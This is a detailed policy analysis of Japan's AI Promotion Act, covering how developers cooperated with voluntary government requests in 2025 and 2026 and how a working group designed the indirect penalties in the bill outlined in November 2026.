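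If a chatbot helped a criminal defraud pensioners in Japan, Article 16 would give the Cabinet Office a reason to ask its American developer what safeguards it had in place, and Article 7 would require the developer to cooperate. A developer that did not reply would probably have failed in that duty, but the Act attaches no consequence to the failure. Officials could not fine the company, inspect its offices or order it to answer, and the Act does not punish a false answer either.

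The phrase "other necessary measures" does not authorize binding orders or penalties, because Japanese officials need a specific legal power to impose either. The drafters expected the phrase to cover things like public warnings, new policies to promote AI and changes to existing systems. Article 25 adds little power. It lets the AI Strategy Headquarters ask people outside government for assistance when it has a particular need, but the drafters had in mind hearing from outside experts.

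The Cabinet Office could write again, question the chatbot's users or ask AISI to test the public version of the model. It could probably also tell the public that the company had not replied, since Article 16 allows it to provide information, although the Act, unlike telecommunications law, has no procedure for naming companies. The privacy regulator could demand a report under its own law if the case involved personal data, and the police could investigate the fraud. But nobody could use the AI Promotion Act to make the developer explain how its safeguards had failed. Some businesses did later refuse to cooperate with inquiries under the Act.

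### The Diet's reservations

Members of the Diet noticed this weakness before they passed the bill. On 24 April 2025 the lower house's cabinet committee attached a supplementary resolution, a list of requests that does not legally bind the government. The committee asked officials not to demand too much work or disclosure from businesses and to respect their trade secrets. But it also asked the government to consider effective measures against businesses that ignored guidance on matters that could pose serious risks, and to act on its conclusions.

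The upper house's committee went further on 27 May. Its resolution mentioned overseas businesses and those that did not follow guidance or advice, and called for stronger international cooperation and effective measures. Like the lower house's committee, it also asked the government to consider regulation, scaled to risk, if new dangers emerged that existing laws and guidelines could not easily handle.

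The full upper house passed the bill by majority vote the next day, as The Japan News' *Japan’s House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025) reported.

Article 2 of the Act's supplementary provisions requires the government to review how the Act is working, taking account of international developments and other changes, and to take any action it finds necessary. The Cabinet Office told the Cabinet Legislation Bureau that the review could lead to new legislation if further risks became apparent after the Act came into force. The January 2025 draft of this article set no deadline for the review, whereas Japan reviews its privacy law about every three years.

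## How voluntary cooperation worked, September 2025 to October 2026

In the 14 months after the AI Promotion Act came fully into force, Japanese officials asked American developers for explanations, product changes and access to new models, but could not compel them to provide any of these. The developers cooperated most readily when it also helped their business in Japan. Officials had less success when they wanted answers about harm or asked a company to give up something valuable.

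### Sora 2 and Japanese characters

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, which makes high-definition video with sound from a written description. Users soon filled the app with videos of Japanese anime characters. On 6 October, the Cabinet Office asked OpenAI to prevent copyright infringement, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025). Minoru Kiuchi, then the minister for intellectual property strategy, announced the request on 10 October.

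The request had no legal force. It also does not seem to have been a formal inquiry under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, which covers government investigations into harm from AI. Comics Beat quoted Representative Shiozaki, a member of the Diet, who wanted the government to consider using Article 16 if the situation did not improve. He suggested asking OpenAI to explain Sora 2's basic specifications, its filters and how the company had responded to deletion requests.

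Kiuchi said on 10 October that OpenAI planned stronger filters, more openness about its training data and an opt-out system for rights holders, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Under an opt-out system, a company can use a character until the owner objects. The digital minister, Masaaki Taira, said in a television interview on 12 October that the government had asked OpenAI to switch to an opt-in system, in which the company needs the owner's permission first. He also wanted a way to pay the owners of characters that appeared on the platform, and a way for them to have videos deleted. According to The Japan Times (2025), Taira said OpenAI had complied with the deletion request.

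Deletion was probably the easiest of these requests for OpenAI to meet, because the owner has to find each video and complain. An opt-in system would have removed many of the app's most popular characters until OpenAI had negotiated licences for them.

Rights holders were not satisfied, and on 27 October the Content Overseas Distribution Association, a Japanese anti-piracy group, sent OpenAI its own written request about its members' work. According to Piracy Monitor, the association had found that much of Sora 2's output closely resembled Japanese content. The association attributed this to OpenAI training on that content, and argued that copying works for training might itself infringe copyright.

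The government's AI expert panel discussed the wider problem a week later. According to its minutes, *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第２回） 議事概要* (2025), Yohei Sadoshima, president of the creative agency Cork, complained that Japanese publishers and game companies had done little more than point out the problem. He said many American AI companies seemed to be shaping the rules on copyright through court cases, and he thought leaving the matter to private companies would take too long.

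### Grok and the missing reply

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and built into his social network, X. In January 2026, users were posting large numbers of sexualized images of real people that they had made with Grok. Several governments began investigating. Japan's Cabinet Office asked X Corp, which runs the network, to make immediate improvements and to report how it planned to deal with the problem.

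On 16 January the minister for AI strategy, Kimi Onoda, said X had not yet responded. If nothing improved, the government would consider "all possible options, including legal measures", according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). One option was guidance under the AI Promotion Act, as Bernama's *JAPAN CALLS ON X TO TAKE MEASURES AGAINST AI-GENERATED SEXUALISED IMAGES* (2026) reported. But X would have been free to ignore that too. The Information Distribution Platform Act did give Japan binding powers over X, but these mainly cover how a platform handles requests to remove posts, not what its chatbot can produce.

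xAI had in fact already changed Grok. On 14 January it announced that it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. According to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), the change applied to all users of X and followed widespread criticism, and the company had put some limits on image editing the week before. Japan may have added a little to the pressure, but it cannot claim much credit for a worldwide change that xAI announced two days before Onoda spoke.

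The Cabinet Office had also asked X for a plan but had not received one by 16 January. X reportedly has tens of millions of users in Japan, so a large Japanese audience is evidently not enough to make a company respond promptly. OpenAI had more reason to cooperate because it was trying to sell to Japanese companies, through its Tokyo office and with SoftBank, and a dispute over anime could have hurt those efforts.

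### AISI's agreement with Anthropic

Anthropic also sought goodwill in Japan. In autumn 2025 its representatives paid a courtesy call on the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. Onoda attended with Akiko Murakami, the head of AISI, and told the expert panel on 4 November that the meeting had been a chance to welcome a memorandum of cooperation between AISI and Anthropic. Such an agreement can give AISI a regular contact at a developer, and possibly technical help, without a new law, but it depends on both sides continuing to find it useful.

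AISI also needs enough skilled people to make use of what a developer offers. At the same meeting, Murakami said AISI's staffing was weaker than its British counterpart's. She wanted AISI to work with outside experts in Japan and abroad to keep up with foreign safety teams.

Other members of the panel doubted that voluntary rules would work on their own. Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, wanted the government to monitor whether companies followed its guidelines. He also proposed more specific guidelines, and progress reports, for providers of AI models that greatly affect people's lives. Arisa Ema, of the University of Tokyo, suggested rewarding companies that managed AI well, much as some investors favour companies with good environmental and social records.

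The government issued its guidelines on 19 December 2025, and the cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan four days later. Both relied on businesses to act voluntarily.

### Asking Washington for Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is extremely good at finding software flaws that hackers exploit. Anthropic feared that criminals would use it for attacks, so it did not put the model on sale. It gave access to about 50 companies and organizations, including American technology giants, through a programme called Project Glasswing. They could use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything similar.

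Every company in Japan had to wait for access to Anthropic's Mythos. Several American banks had access by May, and Anthropic planned to extend it to British and other European banks, according to Reuters' *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026). Until then, the programme had consisted of American organizations and a handful of European ones, according to The Next Web's *Mythos goes to Tokyo*. AISI's memorandum with Anthropic, by then about six months old, had evidently not put Japan in the first group. The AI Promotion Act also gave the government no right to a model that its developer had chosen to withhold.

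On 12 May, officials from Japan's three largest banks (MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho) sought access to the Mythos AI model at a meeting with the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was visiting Japan. The American side indicated it would look favourably on giving them access, according to Jiji Press (2026) in *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. The Japanese government had also asked the US government to help. At a meeting with Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, Bessent said access would come in about two weeks.

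OpenAI was the first to offer access. On 29 May its chief strategy officer told Katayama that the company would give certain Japanese financial institutions, already its customers, access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work. The Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026) records that OpenAI was coordinating with the US government and had set out the arrangement in a memorandum.

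That day, Katayama said Japan had not previously had access to frontier AI. She must have meant the restricted models, since anyone in Japan could use ChatGPT. She cited an assessment by the UK's AI Security Institute, rather than one by Japan's AISI, to show how capable GPT-5.5 was.

Katayama's other answers, in the full transcript republished by Mondo Visione, show that Japan knew little about the decisions it was waiting for. She guessed that the US government was still working out how to handle an executive order and Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon. OpenAI had told her that it faced no such constraints. If she was right, a disagreement between Anthropic and the US government was delaying the defence of Japanese banks.

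A reporter then asked about Anthropic's announcement that it would make technology comparable to Mythos generally available. Katayama replied that Japan had received no notice and would ask Anthropic's representatives there. Anthropic launched such a model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

### The terms of access

Anthropic let the Japanese government and some financial institutions into the programme on 2 June, a week before that launch, when it added about 150 organizations in over 15 countries. Katayama was "very grateful", according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*.

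At her press conference that day, Katayama said the finance ministry and the US Treasury had agreed on Japan's participation and coordinated the announcement. She would not name the banks or say how many there were. Their contracts were private arrangements with Anthropic, and she said the government was paying nothing towards them. Katayama thought the Americans had faced a difficult decision involving defence and classified information, and she praised them for largely keeping to Bessent's two-week timeframe, although the process had taken three weeks.

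Even with access, banks would need the outside companies that build their systems to do much of the testing and repair, because few banks write all their own software. Katayama said Japan had set up a working group on AI threats, its own version of Glasswing, through which banks, suppliers and officials could share what they learned. She did not say which government agencies would use Mythos or mention AISI, so it is unclear whether AISI, the body responsible for evaluating AI models in Japan, could evaluate this one.

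Japan counts 15 industries as critical infrastructure, including finance, electricity and water. The government did not disclose whether companies in the industries outside finance could use Mythos, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). Taira, by then the former digital minister, met visiting Anthropic executives and urged the government to consider how to extend protection to all 15 industries.

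Even the banks remained worried. On 18 June, Tuoi Tre News reported in *Japan bank lobby warns of potential service disruptions due to AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026) that the chair of the banking lobby had warned that lenders might have to suspend cash machines and online banking if advanced models came to pose a serious threat. *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* (Amari, 2026) reports that by August Japanese banks were working with Google and Anthropic to use frontier models in their defences.

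This was the most valuable cooperation Japan obtained in the period, and it took only about two months. But Anthropic and the American government decided when Japan would get the model and who there could use it. The banks were also attractive customers, which a hospital or a small water company would not be. Permission to use a model is also different from an explanation of how it behaves or how somebody misused it, the kind of information the Cabinet Office had wanted about Grok.

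### The second AI Basic Plan

Mythos also changed government policy. The Cabinet Office published a draft revision of Japan's first AI Basic Plan, dated 19 June 2026, only six months after the government had adopted the plan. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, officials had models like Mythos in mind when they emphasized the growing danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The cabinet adopted the final version on 14 July.

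The Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE BASIC PLAN* (2026) committed the government to conducting Article 16 investigations in a "more agile manner". It also committed the government to keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act, because highly capable models were making the risks more complex and serious. Both commitments bear directly on foreign developers, but neither specified new powers, so a company could still decline to reply.

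Most of the new measures relied on cooperation. Under a cybersecurity package called Project YATA-Shield, the government would warn operators of critical infrastructure and begin protective work in finance and a few other fields before extending it to more. It would also use frontier models to check important government systems for vulnerabilities, and work more closely with foreign agencies and AI developers. These plans made Japan's defences more dependent on the companies whose models it was worried about.

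Under the plan, AISI would also get more technical staff and a "fundamentally" stronger role. It would assess frontier models for threats to national security, collect reports of vulnerabilities and accidents from around the world, and help share information in a crisis. Better staff would let AISI learn more from models already on sale, but would not give it access to unreleased models or developers' internal accident records.

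The Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business federation, complained on 23 June that the government had allowed less than a week for comments on the draft, and asked for about a month in future. It wanted officials to keep relying on guidelines and to ensure that a revised law did not discourage voluntary efforts. But it also asked the government to reduce the liability of companies that followed the guidelines, arguing that they otherwise had no incentive to do so. This was an awkward argument for a defender of voluntary rules, and it was close to what Ema had told the expert panel in November.

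### The August transparency principles

While reviewing the Act, the government was also finishing a voluntary code on the problem that Sora 2 had exposed. An expert panel approved a draft on 18 August 2026, and the government planned to apply the code from the autumn to Japanese and foreign companies that develop or provide generative AI. *生成ＡＩ規制骨抜き* (Shimbun Akahata, 2026) gives the most useful account, although it is strongly critical and appeared in the Communist Party's newspaper.

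The code has three principles:

- A company should publish an outline of how it trained its models and what data it used.
- It should answer inquiries from rights holders who are taking legal action.
- It should answer inquiries from people who use its AI, for example about where an image came from, under certain conditions.

Companies should also describe the programs they use to collect material from the internet, and avoid pirate sites. A manga publisher that suspected a developer of training on its work could send the developer a link to a page containing the work and ask whether it was in the training data. Without an honest answer, the publisher can usually find out only by suing.

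A company has several ways to avoid disclosing information. It can decline to accept the code. If it accepts, it must say so on its website and notify the government, but it may then "comply or explain", meaning it can depart from a principle if it gives its reasons. Each principle also states that it does not require a company to disclose sensitive information. There are no penalties. The government applies pressure mainly through a public list of the companies that have accepted, with links to what each has disclosed, so a well-known developer's absence would be noticeable.

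Akahata called the code gutted and blamed business influence. Companies did press for changes. In January, the Japan Association of New Economy prepared comments on an earlier draft, asking which article of the AI Promotion Act the code was based on and what would count as an adequate explanation. It also wanted listed companies to be able to use their existing investor reports instead of a new format. These are reasonable questions about a badly defined duty, and they aren't evidence that business groups wrote the final version.

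The code was due to apply only from the autumn, so by the end of October it was too early to judge whether foreign developers would accept it. It offers rights holders more than OpenAI had conceded on Sora 2, because it covers what goes into a model as well as what comes out, but like those concessions it depends on developers' goodwill.

### When companies did not cooperate

The clearest evidence that voluntary cooperation failed is a statement in the working group's draft outline that some businesses had not cooperated with an Article 16 investigation. 日本時事新聞 notes that the outline identifies neither the businesses nor the investigation. The Grok case does not establish that X was one of them. X had not replied to the Cabinet Office by 16 January, but it may have done so later, and the request may not have been an Article 16 investigation.

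The statement also does not specify how serious the failure was, since a company that refused to answer anything and one that withheld a trade secret could both count as uncooperative. "Some businesses" suggests that others did cooperate, but at least a few had found that they could safely ignore their duty to do so. The working group used their behaviour to argue for binding powers.

Companies behaved better where cooperation benefited them. OpenAI and Anthropic gained customers and influence by supplying their models to Japanese banks. A company that answers an official's questions about harm gains much less, and it may reveal trade secrets or give evidence to people who want to sue it. Its competitors can stay silent without penalty. Voluntary cooperation is therefore least reliable after a serious accident, when a government most needs information and a company risks the most by giving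 it.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate had risen more than sevenfold. Many of the attacks are thought to have involved AI, but the number of reports does not show how many did or whose models the attackers used. The regulator could see the increase quickly because Japanese privacy law requires companies to report such breaches, whereas the AI Promotion Act did not require developers to report criminal use of their models.

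## What the working group and the companies said, October and November 2026

The governing party's headquarters for AI and digital policy held its first meeting on 13 October and questioned Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, about cyberattacks that use AI. Takuya Hirai, who leads the headquarters, thought it extremely likely that attackers had used AI in recent cases, according to *自民党AI・デジタル社会推進本部が初会合 AI使ったサイバー攻撃でアンソロピック幹部から聴取* (春夏冬, 2026).

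On 22 October the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, told Toshiharu Furukawa, the minister for digital affairs and AI strategy, to review the AI Promotion Act and related laws and to strengthen AISI further. Kihara's remarks, published by the prime minister's office, were mostly about getting Japan to use more AI, including robots and self-driving vehicles. He listed stronger AI governance among the matters to settle after the new year. The working group moved faster and had a draft outline ready in four weeks.

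On 26 October, officials presented plans for the review to the panel of experts above the working group. According to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026), they also showed the panel a vision of 2030 in which people receive public support without applying for it. Only 8.9% of the medical, care and welfare sector and 12.4% of logistics and transport were using generative AI. So the government was considering penalties for AI companies while still worrying, as it had in 2025, that Japan used too little AI.

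### The seven members

The Cabinet Office's founding paper for the working group gave a narrower reason for the review. People increasingly feared that highly capable AI, through misuse or unexpected behaviour, would put lives in serious danger. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) lists the members:

- George Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, who chairs the group
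- Naoto Ikegai, the Hitotsubashi law professor who in 2025 had wanted the government to monitor whether companies followed its guidelines
- Naoaki Okazaki, a professor at the Institute of Science Tokyo
- Atsushi Okada and Keiji Tonomura, lawyers in private practice
- Yosuke Okada, chief executive of the Japanese AI company ABEJA
- Miho Naganuma, who represents Keidanren, Japan's main business federation

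Several members of the working group had helped shape the law they were reviewing. Ikegai, Tonomura and Naganuma belonged to the study group that recommended a light-touch law in 2025, and Atsushi Okada sat on the council above it. All four attended a hearing on 12 September 2024 at which Google gave evidence, according to 内閣府's *第4回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024). A majority of the working group therefore already knew the case against penalties at first hand when it supported them in November.

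The working group has no member from AISI, a consumer organization or a foreign developer. However, the Cabinet Office's minutes for April 2026 list Ren Ito as a member of the expert panel to which the group belongs. Ito is a co-founder of Sakana AI, one of the companies the group would hear from.

### The first meeting, 28 October

Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister in the Cabinet Office who had suggested using Article 16 against OpenAI over Sora 2, opened the meeting. He said the government would review the whole legal framework, including the AI Promotion Act, and that simply arguing over whether to tighten or loosen regulation was no longer enough.

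The official minutes give the members' opinions without their names. On Article 16, one opinion was that voluntary information-gathering worked in some places and not in others, and that it might be time to require certain disclosures by law. Article 16 deals with harm that has already happened, and a member asked whether officials should be able to demand a report when harm is only likely. In a cyberattack on a hospital, for example, a warning from the developer is far more useful before the computers fail than afterwards.

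A member also pointed to a gap in Japan's existing laws. Industry-specific statutes apply close to the point of use, so they can govern a bank or clinic that relies on AI, but not a developer that is still building or testing the underlying model.

Others wanted the new rules to be narrow. They argued that the AI law should not cover every risk that involves AI, and that officials should first set aside the risks that privacy law and the industry statutes could handle. They also warned that companies would become too cautious if they couldn't tell whether a rule applied to them. The 2025 study group had made much the same argument against penalties in general, but here it was used to argue for stating clearly what the rules cover.

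It is difficult to set a threshold for which models the law should cover. Officials compared the EU's threshold, which is based on the computation used in training, with one ten times higher in California and some other American states. One opinion was that the amount of computation would fall in future, so Japan would also need to classify models by measuring what they can do. Those measurements would be a better guide to danger, but a company could no longer tell from its own computing records whether the law applied, because someone would have to test the model first.

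Members also worried that if Japan could not enforce its rules against foreign companies, the burden would fall only on domestic ones, so they asked for a system that would be effective abroad. A Japanese developer, whose staff and money are within officials' reach, would have to pay for compliance from the start, while a competitor with neither in Japan could ignore the same rule. This concern applies less to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have offices and large customers in Tokyo, but it applies fully to a developer whose only activity in Japan is offering a model online.

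Open-weight models are harder still. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, so anyone can download and run the model. Members raised the case of an open-weight model whose developer nobody can identify. Officials would have no one to send an order to, in Japan or abroad.

The strongest measures members raised were emergency orders and direct penalties for the dangerous conduct itself, both as points to consider where public safety was at stake. The working group later rejected direct penalties.

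### The four-part grid

On the evening of 9 November the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told foreign governments at an international conference on AI security, hosted by the French government, that Japan would go ahead with reviewing its AI rules, including the AI Promotion Act. She did not commit the government to any particular penalty. Furukawa repeated the remark about the review at a press conference the next day and said Japan wanted to hold its own AI summit soon.

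The working group met again on 11 November, in private. Officials had turned the October discussion into a proposal, which began by sorting AI by capability and by risk:

| | Specified risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI above a certain level of capability | Strong need for binding law | Existing laws and guidelines |
| Other AI | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

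If a powerful model found an unknown flaw in a power company's software and helped an attacker exploit it, the case would probably belong in the top left box, because officials were thinking mainly of cyberattacks and terrorism with CBRNE weapons. If the same model produced a defamatory article, the case would belong in the top right box, and the victim would rely on existing law. Sakana AI's system for drafting bank loan papers would presumably be in the bottom row whatever went wrong with it.

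The grid leaves most of the 2025 approach in place. Its weak point is the bottom left box, because an attacker with some skill and a cheap, older model might do as much damage as a novice with the best one. Existing criminal law covers the attacker in both cases, but the proposal would require only the developer of the more capable model to take precautions or explain itself to the government.

Officials also distinguished AI service providers from users. They thought criminal law and industry statutes, with some help from guidelines, could handle most problems with users. No comparable industry law covered providers, so officials wanted to deal with them first. Officials left open whether the rules should apply during research, during development or only once a company offers a service.

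Under the proposed law, providers that met the conditions would have to take safety measures against the specified risks and report to the government. The government could issue recommendations and penalty-backed orders.

IT之家, relaying Kyodo's account of the meeting, described these powers as a way to deal with malicious companies that refuse to talk to the government after a problem. Kyodo also noted that responsibility is hard to divide when one company does basic research, another builds the model and a third sells a service to the public.

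### Six companies give evidence

The Cabinet Office asked each company how it viewed AI risks such as cyberattacks and CBRNE terrorism, what it was doing about them, and which binding or non-binding rules it thought necessary. Officials had already written up the four-part law for the same meeting, so the companies were better placed to influence its scope than to prevent it.

Anthropic Japan gave the strongest support for regulation. It told the group that voluntary efforts by developers were not enough, and backed clear rules and government oversight, limited to developers of the most advanced models. According to 日本時事新聞, the legal duties Anthropic considered suitable included reporting serious incidents and producing a risk report every six months. In return, Anthropic wanted a single model evaluation and a single report to be valid in several countries. It also wanted companies' reports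 under the Hiroshima AI Process to count towards any legal reporting duty.

This would save Anthropic money, because it could prepare one set of documents for Tokyo, Brussels and California. It could also help Japan, because AISI has few staff and would not have to repeat every test. But a foreign evaluation might miss what Japan most needs to know, such as how well a model resists misuse in Japanese or whether it can attack software that only Japanese utilities use. Officials could accept the common report and keep the right to ask further questions, but each extra question would reduce the benefit Anthropic wanted.

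Google was warier and advised Japan to avoid a rigid approach to frontier AI, especially duties that a company must meet before it offers a model. If Japan wanted incident reports, Google thought they should fit in with existing cyber incident reporting and cover only cases such as those that had actually caused serious damage in Japan. It also wanted safety standards to apply to every provider, regardless of its size, its home country or whether it published its model's weights.

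Google's position on incident reports conflicts with the opinion that officials should hear about likely harm. Under Google's proposal, a company that discovered criminals preparing an attack with its model would have nothing to report until the attack had succeeded and done serious damage. Google has a reasonable case, because developers see a lot of suspicious activity that comes to nothing, and reports of it could overwhelm a small agency. But a rule that requires damage in Japan would also exclude an attack on a German hospital, even though the same criminals might try it in Osaka the next week.

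SB Intuitions, SoftBank's model developer, was more concerned with who would have to follow binding rules than with whether Japan should have them. It asked the government to demand only the information it needed and not to make disclosing trade secrets too burdensome. Like members of the working group, it feared that companies taking precautions in Japan would bear an unfair share of the burden if the rules did not reach foreign providers and servers. It wanted the system to work the same way wherever a provider was located. Its position carries some extra weight because the SoftBank group has a joint venture with OpenAI and so has an interest on both sides.

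The Cabinet Office marked two of the other three papers, from OpenAI Japan and Sakana AI, as closed. It published NTT's, but 日本時事新聞 could not extract the text from the file and so did not report what NTT wanted. The secrecy matters most for OpenAI, one of the bill's main targets, because the public cannot compare its requests with what the government later proposed. There may be a good reason to withhold OpenAI's paper, for example if it describes the company's defences against hackers, but the company's general views on regulation would hardly need the same protection.

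After hearing from the companies, members discussed where to set the capability threshold, which businesses to cover, what powers the state and AISI should have, and what to leave to existing laws and guidelines.

### The case for indirect penalties

The working group held its third meeting on 18 November by circulating papers, a week after the companies spoke. At the start of its draft outline, the group ruled out a general AI law. It considered it inappropriate to regulate the development or use of AI as such, and saw no need to change the national policy of promoting both. It made an exception for dangers that existing law cannot handle because they are unknown or could cause harm on an unprecedented scale.

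The group gave several reasons for acting now. Concern about AI-assisted cyberattacks, CBRNE weapons and unexpected AI behaviour had grown since the start of 2026. California and the EU had already imposed duties on developers. Some businesses had not cooperated with an investigation under Article 16.

The working group argued that when AI has caused serious harm, or is likely to, officials must be able to get facts from the provider quickly and decide what to do. They cannot do this if a company can refuse without consequences, so the group argued that the duty to provide information needs a penalty. It concluded that the penalty should be indirect, applying when a company fails to comply with a demand for a report or a call to take safety measures. It rejected direct penalties for what companies do, or fail to do, in developing or using AI.

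Punishing a company only if it disobeys an order fits the problem better than a direct penalty would. Nobody yet knows exactly which precautions make a frontier model safe, so a criminal offence of taking too few would be hard to define and harder to prove. With an order, officials can tell one company what to fix in one model. But a developer could neglect its safeguards for a year and go unpunished if it obeyed promptly once officials noticed, and they may notice only after an attack.

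EU and American state laws set more direct penalties for breaches. According to a comparison that officials gave the group on 11 November, the EU could fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, while the American state laws allowed civil penalties of up to $1 million.

The draft outline is inconsistent about when a penalty would apply. Its explanation of indirect penalties refers to companies that ignore a recommendation, but its list of what the law should contain attaches penalties to breaches of an order or a duty to report. The list is closer to the proposal of 11 November and to ordinary Japanese practice. The duty to report would require companies to report serious harm as well as answer officials' questions. A company that concealed an accident would therefore break the law before officials had asked it anything, and punishing it for that would be somewhat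 more direct than the group's reasoning suggests.

### Which requests the group adopted

The draft outline has much in common with the evidence of the three companies whose views are known.

| Request | Company | Draft outline |
|---|---|---|
| Limit binding rules to the most capable models | Anthropic | Adopted, but without a threshold |
| Make one evaluation and one report valid in several countries | Anthropic | Only a general aim of matching foreign rules |
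| Impose no duties before release | Google | Left open |
| Require incident reports only for serious damage in Japan | Google | Partly adopted |
| Avoid duplicate reporting | Google | Adopted |
| Protect trade secrets | SB Intuitions | Adopted as something to consider in running the system |
| Treat foreign providers in the same way | SB Intuitions | Adopted for coverage, with enforcement left open |

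These similarities do not prove that the companies influenced the outcome, because members of the group had themselves asked for a narrow law, clear criteria and effective rules for foreign companies two weeks before the hearing. The companies may have had more influence on the passages about trade secrets and overlapping procedures, because these deal with practical burdens on businesses.

The group took a middle course on incident reports. It limited the law to services that could cause serious harm in Japan, and the duty to report covers harm that has occurred, which is close to what Google requested. But the government would also be able to demand reports, and the group wanted it to have information when harm was only likely. This answers a member's October criticism of Article 16.

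Google's objection to duties before release remained unresolved. A duty to take safety measures could mean testing a model before the public can use it, or only watching for misuse afterwards. For developers, this may be the most important question in the proposal, because only testing before release could delay a product in Japan.

The group's test for foreign services was a certain amount of use in Japan, chosen partly so that a company could recognize that it had legal duties there. ChatGPT would presumably meet any reasonable threshold. An open-weight model might not, or its use might be hard to prove, because people can run it on their own computers without the developer knowing. The test could therefore exempt some of the models that members had found hardest to deal with. That would disappoint Google, which wanted those models held to the same standards as its own.

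The draft outline also gives SB Intuitions less than it appears to. It puts foreign and domestic providers under the same duties, but its list of contents for the law does not include a domestic representative or any other way to make a company abroad comply. The five items on the list are safety measures, reporting, recommendations and orders, penalties, and a larger role for AISI. Only the larger role for AISI was entirely new since 11 November, and the group did not explain how much larger it would be.

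The working group thought the original provider of a model should normally be responsible for safety, and that the government should be cautious about imposing the same duties on a business that only adds an already regulated model to its own service. It also suggested exempting specialized services whose design makes them low-risk. Many Japanese AI businesses fit one of these descriptions, so the duties would fall mainly on the few companies that supply powerful general-purpose models, most of them American. The government would depend on those companies for answers whenever a Japanese product built on their models went wrong.

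## The bill outlined on 27 November 2026

The bill outline came nine days after the draft outline and kept its central idea of punishing AI companies for defying the government, not for building a dangerous model. It would require providers of advanced AI services to guard against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The government could make recommendations, issue orders and punish a business that disobeyed an order, Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*.

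IT之家, again summarizing Kyodo, describes the safeguards and the companies that would need them. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), from the Pakistani technology site Paktechstan, gives the longest list of powers and the only figures for the penalties. The accounts from Jiji Press, IT之家 and Faisal agree where they overlap. Most of the powers that only Faisal mentions already exist in other Japanese laws, so they are plausible, but they need to be checked against the text of the bill.

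### Which companies the bill would cover

According to IT之家, the law would apply to any company that offers high-performance AI capable of causing a serious accident and has a certain number of users in Japan. People and businesses that only use AI would face no penalties. A bank that runs Claude would therefore have no new duties, and a criminal who misused Claude would be subject to ordinary criminal law.

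The government would apply these two tests by designating companies as "specified service providers", Faisal reports. Japan's laws for the largest online platforms also use designation. The government would tell each company that it was covered, which helps companies that worry about breaking a rule they didn't know applied to them. But designation is slower than a rule that applies automatically, and a new chatbot can gain millions of users in the weeks that officials might need to designate its developer.

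The draft outline set no numerical threshold for the capability test. A model would have to be able to play a central part in causing serious harm, according to 日本時事新聞. A model that can find an unknown flaw in a hospital's software and write the code to exploit it would probably qualify. A translation model that helps an attacker write a convincing email in Japanese probably wouldn't, even if the email gave the attacker access to the hospital's systems.

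Faisal reports that AISI would assess the performance of AI systems, which suggests that the threshold will not depend only on the amount of computation used in training. If so, AISI would need access to a model before anyone knew whether the law applied to its developer. AISI can buy access to a model on general sale, but it could not have bought access to Mythos in April 2026, when Anthropic was choosing who could use it.

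Users can also be hard to count. OpenAI can count the people who log in to ChatGPT from Japan, but Claude also reaches people through other companies' software, and Anthropic may see only one corporate customer where there are thousands of users. Mythos had very few users in Japan because Anthropic first gave it only to the government and some financial institutions, yet it was the model that had most alarmed officials. If the government counted users model by model, Mythos might escape the law. Faisal's account suggests a better method, which is for the government to designate the company. The number of people using Claude could then bring Anthropic under the law, and its duties could extend to a restricted model such as Mythos.

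The bill expressly includes foreign companies. Faisal expects it to cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek if people in Japan use their services to a certain extent. These are only likely candidates, because the government cannot designate any company until the law is in force. Use of DeepSeek's models in Japan would be hard to count because the company publishes their weights.

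### Companies that build on someone else's model

None of the three accounts of the bill outline mentions companies that build another developer's model into their own products. The draft outline would have left the safety measures mainly to the original provider. SB OAI Japan, the joint venture between SoftBank and OpenAI, would probably benefit, because if it sold a service based on an OpenAI model, OpenAI would be responsible for making the model refuse to help with a cyberattack.

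The draft outline's argument for exempting the Japanese business depends on that business leaving those precautions in place. A developer that publishes its weights loses control of them, and a company that downloads the model can retrain it to answer questions it used to refuse. It would be odd to exempt that company because of precautions it had removed. The argument would also fail if the original developer had too few users in Japan for the government to designate it, because the law would not have secured the model's safety. Even then, the Japanese business might have duties only if it met the two tests itself.

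The drafters will have to decide how much a company can alter a model before the company itself counts as a provider. The threshold matters more to Japanese businesses than to OpenAI or Anthropic, which are covered either way.

### Safeguards

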